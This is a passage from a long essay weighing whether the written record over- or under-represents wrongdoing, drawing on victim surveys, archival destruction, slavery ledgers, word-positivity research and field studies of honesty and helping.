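Asher (2026), in *The National Crime Victimization Survey For 2025 Is Out*, points out that the gap between the old and new survey estimates is generally larger for crimes that victims tend not to report. Motor vehicle theft is an exception. The margins of error are also wide, so the new estimate for rape and sexual assault could plausibly be anywhere from about 640,000 to 1.2 million. Still, the pattern suggests the old questions missed many unreported crimes, and the new ones probably miss some too.

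The British comparison of media and crime figures left open how much unreported offences distort the base rate for sexual crime, and the American surveys don't settle the question. In the 2024 survey (using the old questions), sexual offences were 8.4% of violent crime but only about 4% of the violent crime reported to the police, so the representation ratio would be about twice as high using the police share. With the 2023 reporting rates, however, the two shares are almost the same, so the ratio barely changes.

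The figures for England and Wales are lower. They are probably also steadier, because they combine two years of the Crime Survey for England and Wales. The Office for National Statistics found that 14.7% of people who had suffered rape or assault by penetration since the age of 16 told the police about the most recent assault. About 69% told somebody, most often someone they knew personally, and the rest told nobody. Of those who told someone but not the police, 38.5% thought the police couldn't help and about a quarter thought the police wouldn't believe them.

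Even when a victim goes to the police, the case may never appear in a newspaper. Police arrested the perpetrator in 35% of the assaults they knew about and charged him in 20%, and somewhat more than half of the cases with an arrest or a charge went to court. These figures imply that about 30 to 45 of every 1,000 victims see their case reach court, where a reporter is most likely to hear of it. The exact number depends on how many cases involved both an arrest and a charge.

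Worldwide, about 840 million women, nearly one in three, have experienced physical or sexual violence from a partner or sexual violence from someone else. This estimate comes from WHO's *Violence against women prevalence estimates, 2023* (2025), which draws on surveys from 2000 to 2023 and is summarised in WHO's *Violence against women* (2026). In the last 12 months, 316 million women experienced physical or sexual violence from a partner, according to the press release, which the South African Medical Research Council carries as *Lifetime toll 840 million women faced partner or sexual violence*.

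Killings are a tiny part of this violence. WHO says that partners and other relatives killed roughly 51,000 women and girls in 2023, or about 140 a day. For each one killed, about 6,000 women suffered violence from a partner. The comparison is rough, because some of the killers were fathers or brothers, but even a newspaper that covered every killing would leave out nearly all of the violence.

### Power over sources and archives

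Many victims in the past had no police to go to and no survey to answer, so later readers' knowledge of them depends on who wrote things down and who kept the papers. In *Silencing the Past*, a book about the Haitian Revolution and other contested histories, Trouillot (1995) argues that silences enter history at four points: when people make sources, when others gather some of those sources into archives, when historians choose facts from the archives to build a narrative, and when a society decides which narratives matter. A historian building a narrative can't easily restore what nobody wrote down.

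The book's chapter on a forgotten officer, *The Three Faces of Sans Souci*, shows how this works. Jean-Baptiste Sans Souci was an African-born former slave who became a colonel in the revolutionary army of Saint-Domingue, the French colony that became Haiti. In 1802, after Napoleon sent an army to retake the colony, General Henry Christophe and other Black generals went over to the French for several months. Sans Souci kept fighting. When the generals changed sides again, he refused to take orders from Christophe, who invited him to a meeting and had him killed. Christophe later became king and built a palace, which he named Sans-Souci, near the place of the killing.

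The omission began with the sources, because Sans Souci left almost nothing in his own words and his story depends largely on what his enemies wrote. Historians could consult collections of the French army's letters and reports, but the rebel bands in the hills kept no such files. Historians who used those collections gave Sans Souci a minor part and wrote mostly about the generals who later founded the state. Haitians later had good reason to remember independence as a common victory over France, and a war between Black revolutionaries fitted badly with that memory.

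Visitors to the palace commonly hear that Christophe named it after Frederick the Great's palace at Potsdam. According to Prismatically's *Chapter 1* (2020), a summary of the book, Trouillot remarks that few guides volunteer that Sans Souci was also a man, or that Christophe killed him. Trouillot suspects that Christophe chose the name to erase the memory of his enemy. The evidence for that motive is circumstantial, but the killing is well established, and a visitor could tour the palace without learning of it.

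British colonial officials deliberately destroyed some of their records. As colonies approached independence in the 1950s and 1960s, officials sorted their files in an exercise known as Operation Legacy. In 1961 the Colonial Office told them not to hand over papers that might embarrass the British government, its police, soldiers or officials, expose intelligence sources, or be misused by the new ministers. Officials burned many of these papers and sent others to Britain. If they sank files at sea, they had to use weighted crates and find deep water, without currents, far from the coast. Where a missing file would leave a noticeable gap, they had to put a dummy in its place.

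Some of the files that went to Britain came to light because of a lawsuit. In 2011, several elderly Kenyans were suing the British government over torture in detention camps during the Mau Mau uprising of the 1950s. During the case, the government admitted that it held about 8,800 files from 37 former colonies at Hanslope Park, a secure site in Buckinghamshire. In 2013 it acknowledged that colonial officials had tortured Kenyans and agreed to a £19.9 million settlement covering 5,228 claimants.

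Nobody knows how many of the burned papers described crimes. The same rules covered the names of informers, and some files were probably dull. But when officials remove whatever might embarrass their government, the archive makes that government look better than it was. Even a random sample from the archive will then understate the government's wrongdoing.

### Wrongs that nobody thought to hide

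Slaveholders in the American South usually had no reason to burn their account books, because they weren't ashamed of them. In the 1840s Thomas Affleck, a Mississippi planter, published an account book for cotton plantations, with columns for the weight of cotton each enslaved person picked each day and pages for listing what each person was worth at the beginning and end of the year. Planters who filled it in carefully were documenting a grave wrong, though they thought of it as keeping accounts.

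The ledgers record these wrongs but don't describe them as wrongs. A computer search for words such as "cruel" or "murdered" would find almost nothing. A reader who knows what slavery was can see the wrong on every page, but that knowledge comes from outside the ledgers.

Even mass killing was sometimes recorded as a commercial matter. In 1781 the crew of the British slave ship Zong threw about 130 living captives overboard, and the ship's owners claimed on their insurance for the loss. The case came before the English courts in 1783 as a dispute over whether the insurers had to pay. Lord Mansfield, the judge, said that in law it was as though the crew had thrown horses overboard. Nobody stood trial for murder, and much of what we know about the killings survives because of the insurance dispute.

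Hardly anyone now defends slavery, and not everyone accepted it at the time. Enslaved people ran away, rebelled and, when they could, wrote about what had been done to them. But most of them couldn't write, and several Southern states made it a crime to teach them. So historians who say that people once thought slavery normal are partly describing the opinions of those who kept the written records.

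The law can also keep a wrong out of the statistics. Until 1991, courts in England and Wales generally held that a husband could not be guilty of raping his wife, so the police had no such crime to record. That matters a great deal because 43% of the victims in the Crime Survey for England and Wales said that a partner or former partner had assaulted them. Even now, only 74% of the victims in that survey felt that what had happened to them was a crime. Some of the others may have thought it wrong but not criminal, or seen it as just something that happens.

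Farmed animals are the disputed case. People kill more than 80 billion land animals for food every year, and most of the writing about it concerns prices, yields and tonnes of meat. Official statistics count fish by weight rather than by number. In *Animal Liberation*, the philosopher Peter Singer argues that an animal's pain matters as much as a similar amount of human pain, which would make industrial farming an enormous wrong. Tom Regan reaches a similar conclusion by arguing that many animals have rights. Some philosophers condemn humanity as a whole partly because of how people treat animals.

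Others reject this. Peter Carruthers argues that morality is a kind of agreement between rational agents, so animals, which can't take part in it, have no direct claim on us. Carl Cohen argues that only beings who can understand moral duties can have rights. Roger Scruton defended eating meat but thought factory farming was wrong, so the dispute isn't simply between vegetarians and everyone else.

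The number of wrongs in the record depends heavily on the answer. If Singer is right, the meat trade's statistics describe more wrongs in a single year than all the crime files combined. If Carruthers is right, they describe food production, which involves wrongs only where people are wronged too. A historian can use archives to find out how many pigs a country killed in 1990, but not to decide whether those killings belong in a history of wrongdoing.

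### Harms too dull to report

In October 1924, five workers died after breathing fumes at a New Jersey refinery that made tetraethyl lead, a new additive for petrol. Several had become delirious before they died, and newspapers covered the story heavily. The following year Yandell Henderson, a physiologist at Yale, warned that lead from car exhausts would poison people so gradually that nearly every car would be using leaded petrol before the public noticed.

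He was largely right. The United States didn't start removing lead from petrol until the 1970s. McFarland, Hauer and Reuben estimated in 2022 that more than 170 million Americans alive in 2015 had harmful levels of lead in their blood as young children, mostly from petrol. The harm didn't happen on a particular day that a reporter could have written about, and neither the children who lost a few IQ points nor their parents knew it had happened.

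Historians still argue about what the manufacturers knew and when, and so about how much of this was wrongdoing. But even if we call it negligence rather than malice, it shows a weakness of stories as evidence. Harm spread thinly over a whole population leaves nobody with much of a story to tell, so five sudden deaths made a better story than harm to 170 million people.

Small wrongs go unrecorded for a similar reason. In the 2024 American survey, thefts other than burglary and car theft came to 10.6 million, far more than all violent crimes together, and victims or others told the police about only a quarter of them. Someone whose bicycle is stolen may not think it worth reporting. If he has forgotten the theft by the time an interviewer calls a year later, as he may have, the survey will miss it too.

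### What later writers recover

The argument so far is awkward because all its evidence comes from writing. Anyone who has read Trouillot now knows about Sans Souci. Historians have used shipping records, kept by people who saw nothing wrong in the trade, to estimate that slave traders forced about 12.5 million Africans onto ships for the Americas and that about 10.7 million survived the crossing. The British government's own papers helped to expose what its officials had done. If the written record includes all surviving writing, these later works belong to it as much as the ledgers do, and it leaves out less wrongdoing than it did for a reader in 1800 or 1960.

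However, the silences that historians have broken don't show how large the remaining gap is. Historians could recover the Hanslope Park files because officials had shipped them to Britain instead of burning them. They can't cite a massacre that left no survivors, paperwork or insurance claim. And even after a scholarly book breaks a silence, the silence remains for people who never read the book, as the palace guides show.

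Victim surveys are also part of the written record, so once WHO has published its estimate, the violence against those 840 million women is no longer wholly absent from writing, even though most of their individual stories are. This is a problem for any measure that counts mentions, because a single sentence in a fact sheet can represent more assaults than a century of crime reporting but counts the same as a sentence about one stabbing. Someone who reads statistics may therefore get a fairly accurate idea of how common violence is, which someone who reads only stories does not.

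Surveys also have limits. Biderman and Reiss argued that behind every set of crime statistics, including those from surveys, some institution has decided what to ask and how to classify the answers. They thought it more important to ask which kinds of crime a new method was likely to pick up than how much hidden crime it revealed. The two American questionnaires of 2024 support this view, because they produced about the same figure for robbery but figures for rape that differed by 62%.

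Surveys don't reach everyone. The English survey covers private households, so it leaves out people in care homes and student halls. In the 2025 American survey, only 53% of eligible households completed interviews. Down To Earth's *840 million women worldwide have endured intimate partner or sexual violence* reports WHO's view that all surveys underestimate violence against women, because many women don't disclose it. That is probably true of intimate violence, but surveys can also overcount the crimes in a given year, because people sometimes remember an old incident as a recent one.

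Victim surveys also happen only if someone wants them. In *Brooding Over the Dark Figure of Crime*, a history of how the phrase "dark figure" became popular in England, de Castelbajac (2014) finds that some of its best-known promoters used the dark figure as an argument against such surveys. No comparable survey exists for most of history, and nobody can now interview the people who lived through it.

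### The reply from unrecorded kindness

All of this supports the claim that the record leaves out most wrongdoing. But the record also leaves out most kindness, such as that of Gandhi's brothers who make peace, so the missing wrongs don't show that it makes people look better than they are. This reply is stronger than Gandhi's because the same causes that hide wrongs also hide good acts.

Good deeds can go unrecorded too. People who hid Jews from the Nazis had to conceal what they were doing as carefully as any criminal. Yad Vashem, Israel's Holocaust memorial, has recognised about 28,000 rescuers, but it needs evidence for each one, and some rescuers died along with everyone who could have given it. People without power also left few records of their generosity. The silence Trouillot describes is partly about courage, since many Europeans could not believe that enslaved people were capable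 of organising a revolution. National accounts leave out most of the unpaid care that relatives give to children and old people, because it is so widely accepted as normal. Small favours, such as giving a neighbour a lift, are usually too dull for anyone to record.

Whether the record over-represents wrongdoing therefore depends on the ratio between the reporting rates for wrongs and kind acts, as in the invented population of 1,000 acts. If writers recorded a tenth of all wrongs and a thousandth of all kind acts, they would leave out 90% of wrongdoing, as this view maintains, but still make wrongdoing look a hundred times as common, relative to kindness, as it really is.

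Real figures for crimes between ordinary people support the same conclusion. In England and Wales, about one in seven of the rape victims in the survey reported the crime to the police, and perhaps 3 or 4% of the cases went to court. These rates are shockingly low. But the record would understate these assaults relative to everyday decency only if people wrote down more than 3% of the occasions on which they were patient, honest or helpful, and nobody does.

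The written record can under-represent wrongdoing when the wrongdoers keep it. Colonial governments published annual reports that described their schools, roads and hospitals in detail. Officials preparing for independence had reason to burn papers about torture, but not these reports. In such an archive, nearly all the good works may be recorded, while the share of torture recorded depends on how many files survived.

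## The view that written language as a whole leans towards the pleasant

Colonial annual reports were cheerful, and so is much other writing. Recipes, love letters, travel guides and birthday messages rarely mention murder or torture. People who hold the third view think that supporters of the other two focus on dark parts of the record, such as crime pages and war chronicles, and that ordinary language is more often positive than negative.

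It is hard to say what most writing is like. *From Bias to Positionality* (2026), a paper about language models, points out that the world's texts mix lies, fiction, hate speech, poetry and formal data from many periods, and that nobody can characterise them as a whole. Researchers have therefore taken large samples and asked whether the words in them are pleasant.

### The Pollyanna hypothesis

In 1969 the psychologists Jerry Boucher and Charles Osgood proposed that people everywhere use pleasant words more often than unpleasant ones. They called this the Pollyanna hypothesis, after the heroine of a children's novel who finds something to be glad about in every misfortune. Some of their evidence was that speakers more often add a negative prefix to a good word, as in "unhappy", than to a bad one, as in "non-violent". But the studies they relied on were small.

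Dodds, Clark and colleagues, a group based at the University of Vermont, later tested the idea on a much larger scale in *Human language reveals a universal positivity bias* (2015). They used 24 collections of text in ten languages: English, Spanish, French, German, Brazilian Portuguese, Russian, Arabic, Indonesian, Korean and Chinese. The texts came from books, the New York Times, Twitter, web pages, film and television subtitles, and song lyrics. The researchers took between 5,000 and 10,000 of the most common words from each collection, giving about 10,000 words per language and 100,000 in all. Because they chose words by frequency alone, their own ideas about which words matter couldn't affect the list.

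They then paid native speakers to rate how each word, on its own, made them feel. Raters clicked on cartoon faces on a scale from 1 (saddest) to 9 (happiest), with 5 as neutral. Fifty people rated each word, which produced about five million ratings. In English, "laughter" scored 8.50, "terrorist" 1.30 and "the" 4.98.

In all 24 collections, the median word scored above 5. Spanish web pages scored highest and Chinese books lowest. The kind of source had no consistent effect, since books ranked above Twitter in English but below it in Russian. Ratings for words and their translations agreed closely, with correlations between 0.73 and 0.89.

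Kloumann, Danforth and colleagues (2011), in *Positivity of the English language*, had already given the results for the four English sources:

| Source | Share of the 5,000 most common words that scored above 5 |
|---|---|
| Google Books | 78.8% |
| New York Times | 78.4% |
| Twitter | 72.0% |
| Song lyrics | 64.1% |

These are shares of a word list, in which each word counts once however often people use it. They also make the lean look stronger than it is, because even a word barely above the neutral score of 5, such as "it" at 5.02, counts as positive. The average word on the list from English books scored about 5.5. Dodds and colleagues add that the finding describes language as a whole and that individual texts can be gloomy. The last tenth of *Moby Dick*, for example, has more words such as "shot", "die" and "evil" than the first quarter.

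### What single words miss

To score a whole text, the Vermont group averages the ratings of its words:

**score of a text = sum of (rating × number of uses) ÷ total number of uses**

Averaging word ratings ignores how words combine. Dodds, Clark and colleagues (2015), in *Reply to Garcia et al*, list ratings of 3.86 for "not", 4.98 for "the" and 7.18 for "best". The phrase "not the best" therefore averages 5.34 and counts as mildly pleasant, while "never the worst" averages 3.47 and counts as unpleasant. When the group scores novels, it discards every word rated between 3 and 7 to get a stronger signal. That would leave only "best" and "worst" in these phrases and make both errors larger. Words with several meanings also cause errors. Before scoring *Moby Dick*, the researchers removed "cried", which in that book means speaking loudly, and "Coffin", a common surname in Nantucket.

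A count of pleasant words can be a misleading measure of how positive a text is. Aithal and Tan (2021), in *On Positivity Bias in Negative Reviews*, examined English reviews of restaurants, films, hotels, products and scientific papers, and found that even the negative reviews contained more pleasant words than unpleasant ones. One reason is that critics write "not clean" or "not convincing" instead of using an unpleasant word. In negative reviews of scientific papers, negations came about 20 times as often before pleasant words as before unpleasant ones.

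Still, only 11.3% of the pleasant words in negative reviews came directly after a negation, averaged across the datasets. Aithal and Tan therefore used a trained program to classify whole sentences. Of the sentences in negative reviews that contained a pleasant word, it classed 65.2% as negative. They conclude that writers negate most of these words in some way, but the evidence doesn't establish this. A customer who writes that he was excited to try a restaurant and left disappointed hasn't negated "excited". With or without negation, a text can consist mostly of complaint and still have a pleasant vocabulary.

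The ratings may also be too high. A reviewer of Aithal and Tan's paper suggested that people who see a word without context assume its nicest meaning. David Garcia and two colleagues suspected that the cartoon faces pushed ratings up, since people tend to see an unsmiling face as slightly sad. Dodds and colleagues reply that words such as "the" and "of" came out neutral, as they should. They also compared their ratings with those from a separate survey, and the medians for words in both differed by only 0.07. That is good evidence against a large error from the faces, but it doesn't address the reviewer's suggestion, because raters in the other survey also saw words without context.

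In *The language-dependent relationship between word happiness and frequency* (Garcia, Garas and Schweitzer, 2015), the same critics dispute the claim that common and rare words lean towards the pleasant about equally. The two sides use different word lists and calculations, but for English books both find a slight tendency for more common words to be more pleasant. The critics accept that there is a lean towards the pleasant. In an earlier paper, *Positive words carry less information than negative words* (2012), they had found that people use positive words more often in English, German and Spanish.

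Linguists have raised different objections. Languages of the World's *More on "language as a vehicle for happiness"* (2015) argues that ten languages out of several thousand are too few to support the word "universal", especially when six are Indo-European and none is spoken mainly by hunter-gatherers or nomadic herders. It also objects that the researchers treat writing as if it were language. Both points weaken a claim about human language more than a claim about the written record, most of which is in a few widely written languages.

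### Why good things are common and bad things varied

Unkelbach and colleagues attribute the extra weight of bad things to their rarity and variety, which would also explain why written language leans towards the pleasant. Because good things are common and alike, people keep using the same pleasant words for them, while each bad thing needs its own description. Chicago Booth, the business school where one of the researchers works, gives the example of going to the dentist. Most visits are uneventful and nobody dwells on them, but each painful one can hurt in a new way.

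Alves (2016), in *Manifestations and Consequences of Negative Information's Great Diversity*, suggests why bad things vary more than good ones. On most scales, the good range lies in the middle, with a bad range on either side. A room, for example, can be too cold or too hot, too dark or too bright, and too damp or too dry. These three scales give 27 combinations of low, middle and high, and only one is good on all three.

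The explanation works less well for wrongdoing, because a society can't have too little murder. But wrongs can vary for another reason. People who repay a loan all do much the same thing, while someone who doesn't may forge a receipt, deny borrowing the money or leave town overnight.

Suppose a shopkeeper makes 100 loans and records each one in a notebook. For 94 of them he writes "Repaid with thanks", which contains one pleasant word. The other six borrowers cheat him, and he describes each case in 60 words, including eight unpleasant ones and four pleasant ones, such as "friend" and "promise".

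| Loans | Entries | Words | Pleasant words | Unpleasant words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repaid | 94 | 282 | 94 | 0 |
| Not repaid | 6 | 360 | 24 | 48 |
| All | 100 | 642 | 118 | 48 |

Pleasant words outnumber unpleasant ones by about two and a half to one, yet entries about cheats make up 56% of the text, and every detailed story is about a wrong. A reader who counts the entries will correctly conclude that 6% of borrowers cheated, but one who goes by the stories will remember only cheating. If the shopkeeper's granddaughter later publishes only the interesting entries, unpleasant words will outnumber pleasant ones too.

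The evidence for the account is stronger on frequency than on variety. In *An Experience‐Sampling Study on the Frequency and Diversity*, 453 people reported how they felt five times a day for five or six days, giving 9,413 reports. They felt good more often than bad. Their descriptions of feeling bad were more varied in the preplanned analysis, but this difference did not appear with every method.

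The Vermont group's later work also fits this view. In *Ousiometrics*, Dodds, Alshaabi and colleagues (2021) took about 20,000 English words and phrases that raters had scored for pleasantness, excitement and control. They combined the scores to place each term on a scale from safe ("serenity") to dangerous ("murderer"). With every term counted once, the list leaned only very slightly towards safety. When they weighted the terms by how often people use them, they found a clear lean towards safety in everything they tried: English fiction, Jane Austen, the Sherlock Holmes stories, the New York Times, Wikipedia, American talk radio and Twitter. That pattern would make sense if English has plenty of words for dangerous things but people seldom need them. The researchers now regard the older positivity finding as one aspect of this "safety bias".

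However, part of the lean may have little to do with what people write about. The word "be" is extremely common, in murder reports as much as in recipes, and it has a danger score of −0.30, about halfway from neutral to the safest word on the list.

### Writing that flatters

Some texts are pleasant because the writer wants someone to look good. Obituaries usually pass over the dead person's affairs and unpaid debts. A company's web page lists its prizes but not its fines, and an official history paid for by the regiment it describes is unlikely to cover looting. People do the same for themselves online. Acerbi (2026), in *The cultural ecology of social media*, argues that the success of content there depends partly on how well it serves the goals of the people who post it, including building a good reputation.

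Researchers can rarely measure how far such writing departs from the truth, but dating profiles are an exception. In a 2008 study, Toma, Hancock and Ellison invited 80 online daters to a laboratory, measured their height and weight, checked their ages against their driving licences and compared the results with their profiles. About four in five had misstated their height, weight or age, mostly by a small amount.

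These lies are small, but they show how flattering text can conceal wrongdoing. When a man adds two inches to his height, his profile contains only a pleasant description of a taller man, with no sign of the lie. Flattering genres therefore add to the evidence that the written record leaves wrongs out. Pleasant language also has at least two possible sources, good things that really happened and bad things that people would rather hide.

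### Pleasant words and reports of crime

The word counts suggest that someone who read widely would meet more pleasant words than unpleasant ones, so the first view exaggerates if it calls the written record as a whole dark in tone. But the counts don't show that writers report good and bad acts in proportion to how often they happen. Many of the pleasant words in these lists, such as "comedy", "pleasure" and "perfect", don't describe how people treat each other.

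A text can use mostly pleasant words and still report a lot of wrongdoing. More than three quarters of the most common words in the New York Times scored above neutral, about as many as in books, yet Our World in Data found that the paper heavily over-reports homicide. The word list comes from older articles, published between 1987 and 2007, but the paper is unlikely to have ignored murder in those years. The Sherlock Holmes stories also lean towards safe words, although most of them are about a crime. A story can report a killing in a few words and then describe visitors, train journeys and breakfasts for thousands more.

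Against the second view, the counts show that a pleasant record needn't result from a cover-up, because honest writers will also use more pleasant words if good things really are more common. But the counts don't distinguish honest cheerfulness from concealment, and they don't capture a wrong that the writer describes in neutral terms, as the slaveholders did in their ledgers.

Adding more pleasant writing also can't correct the over-reporting of murder. Another million recipes would make the average word in the record slightly more pleasant, but the ratio of murders to hugs in the record would still be far higher than the ratio in real life.

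## How people behave when someone observes or measures it

Researchers have used lost wallets, street cameras, dice and text messages to count how often people treat one another well or badly in some situations. These counts don't depend on what a journalist or archivist thought worth keeping, so they can help estimate what share of behavior is wrongdoing, which can't be worked out from text alone.

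### Lost wallets

For *Civic honesty around the globe* (2019), Cohn, Maréchal and colleagues handed in 17,303 wallets in 355 cities across 40 countries. Each wallet was a see-through card case with a key, a shopping list and three business cards showing the owner's name and email address. Some also held the local equivalent of $13.45. A research assistant took the wallet to the counter of a bank, hotel, post office, museum or public office, told an employee he had found it around the corner, and left in a hurry. The researchers waited up to 100 days for somebody to email the owner.

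Employees reported 40% of the wallets without money and 51% of those with money. Money raised the rate in 38 of the 40 countries. In three countries the researchers also tried $94.15, and the rate rose again. Fear of getting caught doesn't seem to explain this, because security cameras and onlookers made little difference. When the researchers collected some of the reported wallets, more than 98% of the money was still there. People were 9.2 percentage points more likely to report a wallet if it also held a key, which was useful only to the owner, so some people evidently cared about the owner. In a separate survey, people said that keeping a wallet would feel more like stealing if it held more money.

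The researchers also asked 299 members of the public and 279 leading academic economists to forecast the results for the United States.

| Money in the wallet | Reported in the US, UK and Poland | Public's forecast for the US | Economists' forecast for the US |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 46% | 73% | 69% |
| $13.45 | 61% | 65% | 69% |
| $94.15 | 72% | 55% | 66% |

Among the public, 64% expected returns to fall as the money increased, as did 49% of the economists. Cohn told UZH News, the University of Zurich's news service, that "we mistakenly assume that our fellow human beings are selfish". The forecasts only partly support him. The public predicted an average return rate of 64% across the three amounts, and the actual average was 60%. The comparison is rough, since the forecasts cover one country and the results three, but the public doesn't seem to have underestimated people's honesty overall.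 It overestimated honesty when the wallet held no money, overestimated it slightly when the wallet held $13.45, and underestimated it when the wallet held $94.15.

The study doesn't give a single figure for human honesty either, since average rates ranged from 14% to 76% between countries. A university press release carried by the German news service idw gives 8 to 20% for countries such as China, Peru, Kazakhstan and Kenya. *What Do Cross-Country Surveys Tell Us about Social Capital?*, a follow-up by Tannenbaum, Cohn and colleagues, found that these differences correlate strongly with each country's survey answers about trust and morality. So bad news alone doesn't explain people's beliefs about those around them.

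The main weakness is the setting. Ethics Unwrapped, a teaching site at the University of Texas, points out that the assistant had apparently just decided not to keep the wallet, which may have prompted the employee to be honest too. The employees were also at work, where looking after lost property may be part of the job. Both problems make people look more honest than they are. On the other hand, the study counted someone who put the wallet in a drawer for the owner to collect, but never sent an email, as not returning it, which makes people look less honest than they are.

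### Street fights on camera

In 1964 a man raped and murdered Kitty Genovese in New York, and the press reported that 38 bystanders had watched for half an hour without helping. Researchers have since questioned that account, but it prompted decades of experiments on the "bystander effect", the finding that a person is less likely to help when others are present. That finding doesn't show how likely a victim is to get help from anyone.

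In *Would I be Helped?* (2020), Philpot, Liebst and colleagues studied footage from street cameras in Amsterdam, Cape Town and Lancaster. Camera operators had instructions to record every public conflict, from mild arguments to serious violence. From 1,225 clips, the researchers kept 219 that showed a conflict clearly and began before the police arrived. At least one bystander intervened in 90.9% of them, by calming someone, blocking a blow, pulling an aggressor away or comforting a victim. The rate didn't differ significantly between the cities, and each additional bystander raised the odds that somebody would help by about 10%.

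On average, about 16 bystanders were present and just under four intervened. A reporter could therefore truthfully write that three quarters of the bystanders did nothing, even though the victim nearly always got help.

Police files give very different results for the same kind of conduct. Philpot and colleagues cite a 1983 study of such files, in which a bystander tried to mediate in only 10.8% of assaults, and a more recent one in which the figure was 73.8%. The figures aren't directly comparable, because definitions differ and the clips include many mild disputes. But there is also reason to expect police files to miss successful help. If a friend drags a drunk man away before he hits anyone, there is no assault to report, so the friend's help isn't recorded either.

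The count may be too high, since an open-handed gesture qualified as intervention. It may also be too low, because the cameras had no sound and missed people who only shouted "calm down". The more serious limit is that the cameras covered city centres full of bars and restaurants, so the results may not hold for the townships around Cape Town, where crime is much higher, or for violence indoors.

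### Small requests at home

Most help is less dramatic than breaking up a fight. Rossi, Dingemanse and colleagues (2023), in *Shared cross-cultural principles underlie human prosocial behavior at the smallest scale*, examined about 41 hours of video of more than 350 people cooking, eating, working and talking with family, friends and neighbours. The recordings covered eight languages, including Lao, Polish, Siwu in Ghana and Murrinhpatha in northern Australia. The researchers found 1,100 moments when someone needed immediate help, such as a person to pass a knife or take a pot off the fire. These moments occurred on average once every 2 minutes and 17 seconds.

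Of the 950 final responses counted, the person asked helped in 752, refused in 90 and ignored the request in 108. Murrinhpatha speakers ignored requests more often than the other groups, possibly to cope with persistent demands. Relatives were no more helpful than other familiar people.

Most people who helped did so silently, while those who refused usually gave a reason aloud. A transcript of the conversation would therefore contain nearly all the refusals and miss much of the help. This would happen even if no one in those kitchens preferred bad news, because people tend to leave out what needs no explanation, a habit Gordon and Van Durme described.

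Passing a knife takes almost no effort, though, and refusing a cousin at dinner is awkward. The researchers had long-standing relationships with the communities and saw no sign that people changed their behaviour for the camera. Even if the researchers were right, the videos don't show whether the same people would lend money or help a stranger.

### Lying for money and lying to friends

Economists commonly measure lying by having people roll a die in private and paying them according to the number they report. Nobody can tell whether a particular person lied, but a large group of honest people should report each number about equally often. In *Preferences for Truth-telling*, Abeler, Nosenzo and Raymond (2019) combined 90 such studies, covering 429 versions of the experiment and more than 44,000 participants in 47 countries. They concluded that people lie surprisingly little. On average,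 participants gave up about three quarters of what they could have gained by lying.

Either a few liars or many could account for that amount, so it doesn't mean three quarters of participants were honest. Suppose the die pays $1 per point. Honest reports average 3.5, and if everyone claimed a six the average would be 6, so lying can add at most 2.5. If people take a quarter of that, the average report is about 4.1. One participant in eight could produce this average by rolling a one and claiming a six. So could five in eight, if each of them added a single point. Researchers can narrow the range by looking at how often each number is reported.

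These lies also have no obvious victim, since the money comes from a research budget. A person who won't cheat an economist out of a few dollars might still lie to his wife about an affair, because he has far more to lose by telling the truth.

Surveys cover everyday lies, but they rely on liars to report them. Serota, Levine and Boster (2010), in *The Prevalence of Lying in America*, asked 1,000 American adults how many lies they had told in the past 24 hours. Sixty percent said none, and 5% told almost half of the lies. In a later British study, Serota and Levine (2014) again found a small group of prolific liars, a pattern that also appears in violent crime. They defend self-reports by citing research in which people who admitted to more lies also lied more on other measures. That research makes the pattern credible, but it doesn't show that any respondent reported every lie.

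The 60% who told no lies yesterday may still lie on other days. Markowitz (2022) summarises research that followed university students for longer and found that some had "bad lie days" on which they lied much more than usual. In the same research, 90% of the lies were white lies. Kant thought all lying was wrong, but many people see nothing wrong with praising a friend's terrible cooking, so how much of this lying counts as wrongdoing depends partly on whose view we accept.

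Serota (2021) notes that earlier studies put the average at one or two lies per person per day. At that rate, American adults alone would tell hundreds of millions of lies every day, nearly all of them unrecorded. If even a tenth of those lies are morally wrong, they far outnumber the crimes in any police archive, which supports the view that the record leaves out most small wrongdoing.

### What people do, see and hear about

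Unlike the studies so far, *Morality in everyday life* (Hofmann, Wisneski and colleagues, 2014) makes it possible to compare the acts people encounter directly with those they learn about from others. Its 1,252 participants, adults in the United States and Canada, received five text messages a day for three days, at random times between 9 a.m. and 9 p.m. Each message led to a short survey in which they reported whether, in the past hour, they had done, been the target of, witnessed or learned about a moral or immoral act, or none of these. They decided for themselves what counted as moral and described each event in their own words.

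The study produced 13,240 replies, and 28.9% of them mentioned a moral or immoral event. Moral events (2,029) and immoral ones (1,799) were almost equally common overall. Participants did and received more moral acts than immoral ones, but they were more than twice as likely to learn about an immoral act as a moral one.

*Moral punishment in everyday life* (Hofmann, Brandt and colleagues, 2018) gives separate counts for some of the immoral acts in the same data, which make it possible to estimate the skew. Participants reported suffering 165, witnessing 317 and learning about 878. If they learned about more than twice as many immoral acts as moral ones, they learned about fewer than 439 moral acts.

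| How participants encountered the act | Moral | Immoral | Immoral share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did it, received it or saw it | More than 1,590 | 921 | Less than 37% |
| Learned about it from others | Fewer than 439 | 878 | More than 67% |

Among the acts people did, received or saw, there were about 0.58 immoral acts for each moral one. Among the acts they heard about, there were more than two immoral acts for each moral one, so the ratio was at least 3.4 times as high. The figure of 878 leaves out any incomplete replies, but including them would widen the gap.

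This is good evidence that information about other people's conduct leans towards wrongdoing. The skew is much smaller than the 43 for homicide in the New York Times, perhaps because much of what people tell each other concerns smaller acts. However, the learned-about acts came from gossip as well as the media, so they don't measure the written record alone. Some may also have happened far away, while the acts people saw or did come from their own surroundings. If the distant events really were worse, part of the gap comes from that difference in location.

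The record may be skewed partly because people punish wrongdoers by talking about them. Salerno and Slepian (2022) found, in a series of experiments and surveys, that people are more willing to reveal someone else's secret if they think it immoral, partly because of moral outrage. ASU News (2022) reports that participants passed on 26% of the secrets that people close to them had confided. So a wrongdoer may hide what he did, as the second view says, but once someone else knows about it, its wrongness makes it more likely to spread.

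People may also want harsher punishment for immoral acts they only learn about than for those they witness. After adjusting for how wrong each act seemed, Hofmann and colleagues found that participants' desire to punish, on a scale from 0 to 6, averaged 2.92 for acts they had only learned about and 2.47 for acts they had witnessed. A retelling may leave out mitigating details, such as the exhaustion of a man who snapped at a waiter, but the study didn't test that explanation.

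In *Some good news about everyday moral life*, Koleva (2014) interprets the results as showing that people do and encounter more good than bad, but warns that they rest on self-reports. Participants had an obvious motive to remember their own good deeds. Their reports of how others treated them are better evidence, because people have less reason to flatter others, and these also included more good acts than bad.

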